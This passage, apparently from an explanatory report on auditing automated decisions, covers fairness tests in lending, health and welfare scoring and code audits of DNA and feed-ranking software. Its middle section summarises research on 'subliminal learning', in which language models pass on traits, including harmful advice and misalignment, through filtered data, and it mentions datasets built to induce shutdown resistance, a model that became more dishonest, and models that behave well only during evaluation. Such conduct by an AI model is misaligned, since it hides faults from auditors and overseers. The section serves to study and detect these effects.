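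The link weakened as the training sets grew. Shome and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models trained on more examples learn to predict more fairly despite biased data. A simpler explanation may be that large random samples of the same data resemble one another, which leaves too little variation to show a correlation. The early check also failed when the researchers changed the number of *features*, the facts about each person that the model receives. Adding features usually made the models fairer, but the data measures do not depend on features. A lender that added employment history to its model would get the same result from the early check, even if its approvals changed a great deal.

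### When cleaning makes things worse

Developers usually clean records before training on them, typically with automatic tools that fill in missing values, replace extreme ones and correct labels that look wrong. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, by Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, examines how this affects fairness, using 26,400 models trained and evaluated on census, credit and health data. It uses two of the measures from the lending example: the share of good applicants approved and the share of approved applicants who turn out to be good. The table shows how often cleaning changed the gap between groups, across combinations of dataset, model, measure and cleaning method.

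| What the software repaired | Fairness worse | No significant change | Fairness better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 23.6% | 59.3% | 17.1% |
| Extreme values | 19.6% | 72.2% | 8.2% |
| Suspected wrong labels | 33.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% |

Cleaning the data usually left fairness unchanged, but when fairness did change, it was more likely to get worse. The gap between groups in the share of good applicants approved, which matters more to applicants, widened in 32.7% of combinations and narrowed in 7.5%. The accuracy of approvals, which matters more to lenders, became slightly more equal on balance. Correcting labels improved the models' overall accuracy more than 90% of the time, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have judged it a success, even in the third of cases where fairness got worse.

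Part of the problem is that software can't always identify errors correctly. In the census data, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them. Filling the blank with the most common occupation gives them an occupation they never reported, while a separate "missing" value lets the model learn what the blank means. For categorical columns like this one, the separate value improved fairness more often than the alternatives did.

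Guha and colleagues had no verified records to compare with, so they couldn't tell how many of the flagged entries were wrong. Missing values were more common among disadvantaged groups in four of the six comparisons, but other suspected errors showed no such pattern. In 38 of 40 cases, at least one cleaning method didn't reduce fairness, and in 20 at least one improved it. A developer can find such a method by training a model on each version of the data and comparing the results across groups, but not by inspecting the data alone.

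### A preference hidden in numbers

All of these checks count something visible in the data, such as a word, a face or a label. Developers now also train models on text that other models have written, and such text can pass on a trait without containing any reference to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this *subliminal learning* in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, April 2026).

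Their main experiment uses two copies of the language model GPT-4.1 nano. The first, the *teacher*, receives a standing instruction that begins "You love owls." The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers and collect 30,000 answers. They filter out any answer that isn't a list of numbers in the right format and keep 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tune the second copy, the *student*, on those 10,000 answers, without ever giving it the instruction about owls.

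Finally they ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings. It named owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from teachers with no instruction, or with instructions about other animals, produced no comparable shift, so the shift must come from what this particular teacher wrote.

The same thing happened with a more serious trait. The researchers fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-4.1, on code with security holes, which was already known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This teacher also wrote lists of numbers, from which the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to school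 mathematics problems. The researchers discarded 56% of them, including every wrong answer and anything that another model judged suspect. About 8% of the student's answers were still harmful, including some that recommended murder.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait by reading the most frequent outputs, having a language model judge the data, and showing a model the data in its prompt instead of training on it. None of these methods worked reliably. The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights.

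A short calculation shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each weight. In the simplest case, the student learns by reducing the squared difference, so its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of the two moves is Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, which equals the squared length of *J*Δ and can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, and so towards its other behaviour. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so this guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only the direction of one small step, so experiments are needed to measure how much of a trait the student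 picks up.

Animal preferences are easy to count but have little to do with fairness. Cloud and colleagues leave open which traits can pass this way. In related experiments, the teacher answered ordinary questions and a filter removed every answer that hinted at its preference, but favourable attitudes to the United Kingdom and to Catholicism still passed to the student. These attitudes are closer to the biases that concern fairness auditors. None of the experiments described here tested whether a model that screens loan applicants could pass on a bias against one group.

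### When it happens

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect would matter outside the laboratory. They pointed out that experiments on open models usually used LoRA, a shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, or *adapter*, whose size depends on a number called its rank. They found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student model trained with a standing instruction that named it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the researchers kept that instruction. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in 13.0%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

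In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this. Small adapters need larger training steps than big ones, and once the team tuned the step size for each adapter size, students with the smallest adapters picked up the teacher's trait most strongly. The students trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when all its weights were retrained, and 87% of the time with the smallest adapter. Penalties that keep the new weights small, or close to the old ones, also strengthened the effect. So did more data, which suggests that retraining every weight delays the problem more than it prevents it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also grows with more data in models that process images as well as text.

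The same data produced both the 3% and the 87% results, and only the training settings differed, so an auditor who has the data but not the settings can't predict which student will result. Ordinary choices that developers make to save money or to avoid changing a model too much can pass on the trait. Feng and colleagues also found that asking students directly can fail to reveal the trait. Many students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, when asked for a favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers.

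A model can pick up another model's preferences from paraphrased text, which is a more routine kind of training data than lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu had teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated matters. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team discarded any that changed the meaning or mentioned animals. Students trained on the dolphin teacher's paraphrases still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 18 points when the sentences being faithfully paraphrased were insults to dolphins. The effect was similar for eagles, small for two other animals and not significant for a third. The team tested only one model and did not have people check the paraphrases as a whole, so slight differences in meaning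 may have remained. Even so, an auditor who read the insults would be unlikely to predict that they would make a model favour dolphins.

### Screening the data before training

The model that will be trained on a dataset might help reveal a trait that people can't see in the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the model over the dataset before training it on the dataset, and average its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while asking for its favourite animal, leader or place. They use the altered answers to forecast the effect of training, which takes about a fifth of the computation of training itself in their main example. The table gives their results for one model, Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers naming each item.

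| | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o had found nothing in any of these datasets, so the two good forecasts are an advance. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but would have given little warning that the model would name him almost every time, and the forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but an auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't choose the multiple that way.

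Other attempts to detect a trait from a model's internals have been less successful. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found no sign of the trait in a model's activations on lists of numbers. They found one in the gradients (the changes that training on the data would make) when they had given the teacher its preference by altering its activations directly, but not when they had used a written instruction. In the successful case, they already knew which animals to look for, and they doubt they would have recognised the signal otherwise.

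Madl (2026) argues in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the right check depends on where in the network the trait passes from teacher to student. In a small digit-recognition network, he compared the direction of the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher had moved. The closer the match, the more of the trait the student later picked up, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. In real language models, he found no screen that works before training.

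Some traits can still be detected after training. Madl removed a company's name from everything the student trained on, but the probability the student assigned to that name still rose about 2,500-fold on average across the names he tried. A scan for words that have become unusually likely can detect this, and an edit to the model's output layer can undo it. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, passed to students at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits he tried detected it.

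A more general method is to find what several datasets from one teacher have in common. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record how its weights change. Skills such as arithmetic or summarising should change the weights by different amounts in different datasets, while a trait of the teacher should appear about equally in all of them. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the matrix describing how the changes vary, the method computes *S*⁻¹Δ̄, which gives less weight to directions in which the changes differ between datasets. The auditor then amplifies the resulting direction and observes what the model starts to talk about. In the trials, students began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering questions unrelated to animals. Subtracting a suitable multiple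 of this direction removed the preference and barely affected task performance.

This is the most promising detection result so far, because auditors don't have to guess the trait in advance. The method requires several varied datasets from the same teacher and a trial training run on each. The experiments covered only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion weights, and the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find.

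### Ordinary text with unexpected effects

Training data can have surprising effects even without a hidden code. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after release. To study many such cases, Ye and colleagues automated the search for them. In one of their four methods, a language model describes possible datasets and writes matching examples, and a small model trains on those examples. The program then keeps and modifies the descriptions that produce the target behaviour while still looking innocent. Together, the four methods yielded 6,575 datasets that read like normal training material but produce one of eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown.

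Machine learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was correct in 86%. Auditors should therefore have both people and a strong model read the data, since the model seems to detect patterns that people miss. But a real auditor has no list of likely behaviours to choose from, and the collection was built to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary datasets have surprising effects.

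### Checking where the data came from

Gisler and colleagues, whose paraphrases passed every check on content, suggest that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data (the teacher) may still work as safeguards. A developer that records which model wrote each item can examine that model for unwanted traits before using its output. A preference that is invisible in a list of numbers is obvious when someone asks the teacher about it. The record also lets the developer choose a teacher from a different base model, which weakens the transfer, although Feng and colleagues saw faint transfer between base models. Egan and colleagues' method also requires a record of which datasets share a teacher.

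Testing the teacher tends to reveal only the faults that testers look for. Cloud and colleagues add that a model that behaves well only during evaluation would do well on the tests but could still pass its faults on to a student. They recommend examining a model's internal workings and history as well as its answers.

Provenance is also hardest to establish for text copied from the web, where developers need it most. A company can keep records of the text its own models produce, but model-written web pages rarely name the model, and the audits of CommonPool showed that even the address of the original page may be missing. Deliberate tampering makes this worse, because a few hundred planted documents can alter a large model's behaviour, and that is far too few to find by checking a random sample from billions of documents.

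## Checking the target, the inputs and the cut-off

Accurate, well-documented data can still produce an unfair model, because the developer decides what the model learns from them. In a design review, the developer has to justify the target, the labels, the inputs, the cut-off and how the training procedure treats errors. A procedure that penalises a missed loan default four times as heavily as a false alarm produces a more cautious model than one that penalises them equally. Much of this work requires only documents and conversations, so a reviewer can start before anyone has trained a model.

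### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use risk scores to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores. They had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and, unusually for outsiders, they knew the algorithm's inputs and target.

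The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its target was each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this to barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Ranking patients by accurately predicted cost therefore places a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

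The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents the increase as the effect of replacing cost with a better target, but no trained model produced it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in their target, the top 3% was 14.1% Black with total cost as the target and 26.7% Black, nearly double, with chronic conditions. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) and a larger share of active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%).

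The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. With this target, Black patients had 7,758 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, down 84% from 48,772.

Several reasonable inspections would have missed the problem:

| Inspection | Likely finding |
|---|---|
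| Dataset audit | Cost records are accurate; nothing looks wrong unless the auditor compares spending with illness |
| Code review | Race is not an input, and the program predicts cost as intended |
| Output test of selection rates | The algorithm selects Black patients more often than White patients |
| Output test of predicted against actual cost | Almost no difference between groups |
| Output test of illness at equal scores | Black patients are much sicker |
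| Design review | The target is cost, which depends on access to care as well as on need |

The selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so White patients were selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. An auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm was unfair to White patients. Doctors who saw the scores during live review corrected only a small part of the bias. The output test that does reveal the bias requires medical records as well as scores, and an auditor would think of running it only after asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

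Some lenders still rely on the kind of check this algorithm passed. In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors describe how US financial institutions test for discrimination. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predicted default rate for each group with the group's historical rate, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the disparity worse. This comparison can't show whether the historical rates resulted from unfair treatment.

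### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked, sometimes with home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, obtained the model and the code that trained it. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left them in the source code of some charts. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the tests that followed.

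An auditor can spot possible fairness problems in the list of inputs before any testing. The 315 inputs include age, gender, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and about 20 measures of language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect racial discrimination to select people as high-risk because of their language.

The journalists measured the effect of an input by making two copies of the data that differed only in that input and running both through the model. When everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. Making everyone female instead of male raised the number by a factor of 1.25. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data, but giving everyone one child had only a small effect, so most of the difference came from other inputs associated with parenthood, such as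 past relationships. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as someone with the opposite characteristics. Some of the altered records may combine traits that rarely occur together.

The labels were also poor, because "fraud" included honest mistakes. The city had found many of the people in the data through anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. Age influenced the score more than any other input, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The journalists never received the fraud labels, so they could show whom the model flagged but couldn't compare how often it was wrong about each group.

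van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before using the model by scrutinising its categories. For language this is convincing, because anyone reading the list would have noticed 20 inputs about it. The list could not have revealed how much each input mattered, or that parenthood worked mostly through other inputs. For that, the city needed to run tests, and its code already contained a script that checked whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

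The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to the WIRED story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. By then the city had changed the model's inputs four times without removing the bias.

### What remains after a deletion

Deleting inputs often fails because the remaining ones carry the same information. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None used the sensitive attributes as inputs, but the simplest model still had a selection ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group, and a more accurate neural network had one of 0.58.

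Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, traced the mechanism in 1.34 million loans from the US platform LendingClub. The groups are income brackets, because the data do not record race or sex. With every input available, the model caught 72.8% of the defaulters who earned under $50,000 and 56.0% of those who earned over $100,000, a gap of 16.9 percentage points. Deleting income reduced the gap to 7.5 points. Much of the remaining gap came from the loan's interest rate. LendingClub had charged high earners slightly less, even those who later defaulted, and the model predicted a lower risk of default for loans with low rates. Deleting the interest rate as well reduced the gap to 3.6 points, which Boddupalli attributes mainly to the size of the loan, since people with higher incomes tend to borrow more. Income is relevant to repayment, so the original gap isn't necessarily unfair,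 but a protected attribute can also affect a model's predictions through other inputs after it has been deleted.

The lenders that Black and colleagues studied look for proxies by asking whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and measuring its correlation with protected characteristics. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs that modellers may use, must investigate or must avoid. This works for what *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls simple proxies, which are single inputs linked to a protected characteristic. Complex proxies, which are sets of inputs that together reveal the characteristic, can be missed. Suppose one group is half young homeowners and half older renters, and the other is half young renters and half older homeowners. Neither age nor home ownership is correlated with group membership, but the two together always identify the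 group.

To catch complex proxies, a reviewer can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs at once. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) did this with the records of 30,000 credit customers in Taiwan, and its models predicted gender with an AUC of up to 0.65. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5. The study shows that the inputs contain some information about gender, but not that either sex got worse decisions, since all twelve of its models for predicting default did well on three standard fairness measures. Navya and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the result as proof of hidden bias.

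A disparity in the results doesn't settle whether a system discriminates. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) stresses in a discussion paper that this takes a normative judgement about the context. A reviewer who has found a proxy still has to decide whether its use is justified. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people in one postcode often default. If the postcode is also a proxy for skin colour, deleting it protects some applicants but may discard real information about repayment.

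### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted outside experts, limited the model to 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs.

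The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Officials then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
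|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

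To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and more to those who were not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. A common formula weights each record by P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label), which makes the label equally frequent in every group after weighting. Amsterdam's version almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the table's last measure and the gap between parents and other applicants. Even so, the model now looked fairer overall than the caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

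In the pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but the chance of finding a problem in each one hardly changed. The city announced in late November that it was shelving the project.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. The city flagged every application that scored above 0.56, a cut-off it could easily have raised. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. To adjust a score for this difference, one multiplies its odds by the new base odds and divides by the old. A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases but only 7% of live ones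 deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, the corrected odds would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.10. That is a probability of roughly 9%, so the city would have been investigating people who very probably had nothing wrong with their applications.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and the investigators found no clear cause. The model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't check whether the caseworkers would have done better on the same applications. The city's entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes more equal treatment among its advantages.

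### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A reviewer who finds a disparity can ask the developer to look for another model that does the job equally well with a smaller disparity. One may exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. In the earlier lending example, the model approved 50 people in group A, of whom 2 would default, and 35 in group B, of whom 3 would default. Suppose another model approves 47 in A and 38 in B, with the same number of defaults in each group. The lender still makes 85 loans and has 5 defaults, but the selection ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. However, the share of good applicants approved falls from 80% to 75% in A and rises to 87.5% in B, so the second model is less discriminatory by one measure and more discriminatory by another.

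*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes from this multiplicity of models that accuracy and fairness don't always conflict. Alcarva's results fit that view, since reweighting the training data raised the selection ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Those results come from one lender's data, and the accuracy lost elsewhere depends on which models a search finds. A developer who doesn't search would choose the fairer of two equally accurate models only by chance.

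According to Black and colleagues, most lenders search for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining, which is unlikely to deal with complex proxies. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2% of the best performance. This second method is better, but with so many candidates, some will look fair on the test data by luck. The developer should therefore check the chosen model on fresh data.

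Lenders also create obstacles themselves. Many keep demographic data from the people who build the models, for fear of breaking the rule against treating applicants differently by race. The modellers may be told to change a model without seeing the test results they need to work out how. For the same reason, many lenders avoid methods like reweighting, which require group data during development. Executives decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and some modelling teams accept no loss. One interviewee found this refusal inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it.

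Legal pressure for these searches has weakened. The official US commentary on equal credit rules, quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, used to say that a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test in April 2026. Similar liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The change may matter a good deal in practice, since a lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

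### Whether to build the system at all

None of these checks tests whether the prediction should be made at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit that begins after an institution has set its goal can give an unjust policy technical authority. For example, a welfare-fraud model with equal error rates across groups could still serve a punitive system.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, made this objection while the city was building Smart Check. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that he doubted the council would ever have supported the project, given its members' feelings about the benefits system.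 The city's own figures support a better reply, which is that cancelling the model left in place a process where caseworkers were already investigating people, more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, and the caseworkers' mistakes were also unequal.

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a wider audit that establishes who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits from it and who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. They point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already asks organisations to decide whether an AI system is appropriate before going ahead. In the health-care case, a written justification for using cost to measure need would have exposed the weakness of that measure early.

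Asking these questions achieves less when the people who answer them cannot stop the project. The Participation Council persuaded Amsterdam to use fewer inputs in Smart Check and to exclude age, but the city carried on when the council told it to stop. The city gave up Smart Check more than a year later, after the pilot had tested the model on people applying for welfare.

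## What reading the source code shows

A design review depends heavily on the developer's account of the system. Outsiders could check that account by reading the source code, but they seldom get the chance. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one in which researchers had inspected source code directly.

### Three things called "the code"

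People who ask a company to publish "the code" may mean the pipeline, the model weights or the decision rules. The *pipeline* is the software that prepares the data and trains the model. It shows an auditor which records the developer dropped, how the software filled in missing values and which errors the training penalises. The *model weights* are usually in a separate file, and in a large model nobody can understand them by reading them. The *decision rules* turn the model's score into an outcome, for example through a cut-off or a multiplier that moves some posts down a feed. People write these rules, so a reviewer can follow them step by step if the published code includes the numbers they use. Developers often keep those numbers in a separate configuration file so that they can change them without changing the program.

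Training code alone can't show how a model will treat a particular person. Suppose a lender's model multiplies an applicant's years of credit history by a weight *w* and subtracts the number of missed payments. The training code chooses the *w* that best fits past loans, so the value of *w* doesn't appear in the code. The same code might produce *w* = 0.5 from one file of past loans and *w* = 0.1 from another. An applicant with two years of history and one missed payment would score 0 with the first model and −0.8 with the second. If the cut-off is −0.5, the first model would approve the applicant and the second would refuse.

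Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that two models generally behave more alike if they share only their training data than if they share only their training algorithm.

### The argument against relying on disclosure

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to make automated decisions accountable. This challenged the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would bring accountability. Disclosure may be insufficient because code is hard to analyse, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can work out how every program will behave. A reader also can't tell whether the published program is the one that made a given decision.

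Disclosing the source code may be unnecessary because an organisation can prove some facts about a program while keeping it secret. The organisation first publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the program. The string reveals nothing about the program, but the organisation can't later pretend that it came from a different one. For each decision, the organisation then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the committed program produced the result from the person's data. Applicants could use these proofs to check that an agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

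Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination. For example, a proof could have correctly shown that the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost treated every patient's records identically, but Black patients still had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

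### A hidden function in a DNA tool

A code review can answer many questions about a program that contains no learned model. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was present in evidence that mixed several people's DNA. According to ProPublica, the office said it had used the tool in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017. The office successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to examine the source code until 2016, when the federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered it to give the code to the defence in one case.

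Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert, found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that this contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony, in peer-reviewed publications and at conferences. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the review revealed a flaw that tended to make the software overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

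Discarding data can overstate the evidence against a suspect because DNA analysis programs typically compare DNA at several places in the genome and multiply the results. In a hypothetical case, the evidence at each of two places is ten times more likely if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not, and at a third place it is ten times less likely. The combined result is 10 × 10 × 0.1, or 10, but a program that drops the third place would report 100.

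An output test would probably have missed the function, because the tester would have had to try the circumstances that triggered it and then recognise that the answer was wrong. Reading the code showed that the function existed and what it did, but not how much it changed the result in a particular case. Measuring that requires running the program on that case's data with and without the function. Caproni later lifted the order that kept the code confidential, and ProPublica published the code online, as its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes.

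The case also counts against the idea that disclosure is unnecessary. If the office had cryptographically committed to its program and proved that it used that program in every case, the proofs would have been valid, because the hidden function was part of the program. Cryptography could have exposed the problem only if someone had turned the published method into a precise specification and demanded proof that the program followed it.

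### A welfare score that anyone can recalculate

The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, uses a learned model to choose which claimants to check. *French family welfare scoring algorithm challenged in court by 15 organisations* (2024), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the model produces more than 13 million scores a month, covering households with more than 32 million people. The group's *CAF* quotes a former director of the benefits system who called the algorithm "neutral" and "the opposite of discrimination" because no one could explain why it had targeted a file.

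La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* includes source code for the model, which the group obtained after months of effort, and a list of the variables and their weights. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the program gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds the coefficients and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 1. If the conversion is the usual logistic one, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*) for a total of *s*, then a characteristic with a coefficient of +0.89 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.4, and one with a coefficient of −0.81 multiplies them by about 0.44.

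Anyone can use these numbers to calculate and explain a household's score, which refutes the director's claim. Low income and unemployment are among the factors that raise the score. Claimants would not have learned this from a zero-knowledge proof of consistent treatment. The publication was useful because it included the weights and the model was simple enough for people to understand them.

The weights don't show how often the model is wrong about poorer households, because that depends on what the investigators find. CNAF may know more, since La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. La Quadrature is suing over the algorithm in France's highest administrative court, so this is one party's account of the study. CNAF released the version in use on 15 January 2026, having previously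 refused to.

### Five releases from Twitter and X

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Elon Musk, its owner, said this would let outsiders work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. The company, since renamed X, has published several versions, all using the same basic formula. A model predicts the probability of each action a viewer might take on a post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The program multiplies each probability by a coefficient and adds the results, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed. X calls the coefficients "weights", but its staff choose them, unlike the model's weights.

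| Release | Trained ranking model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
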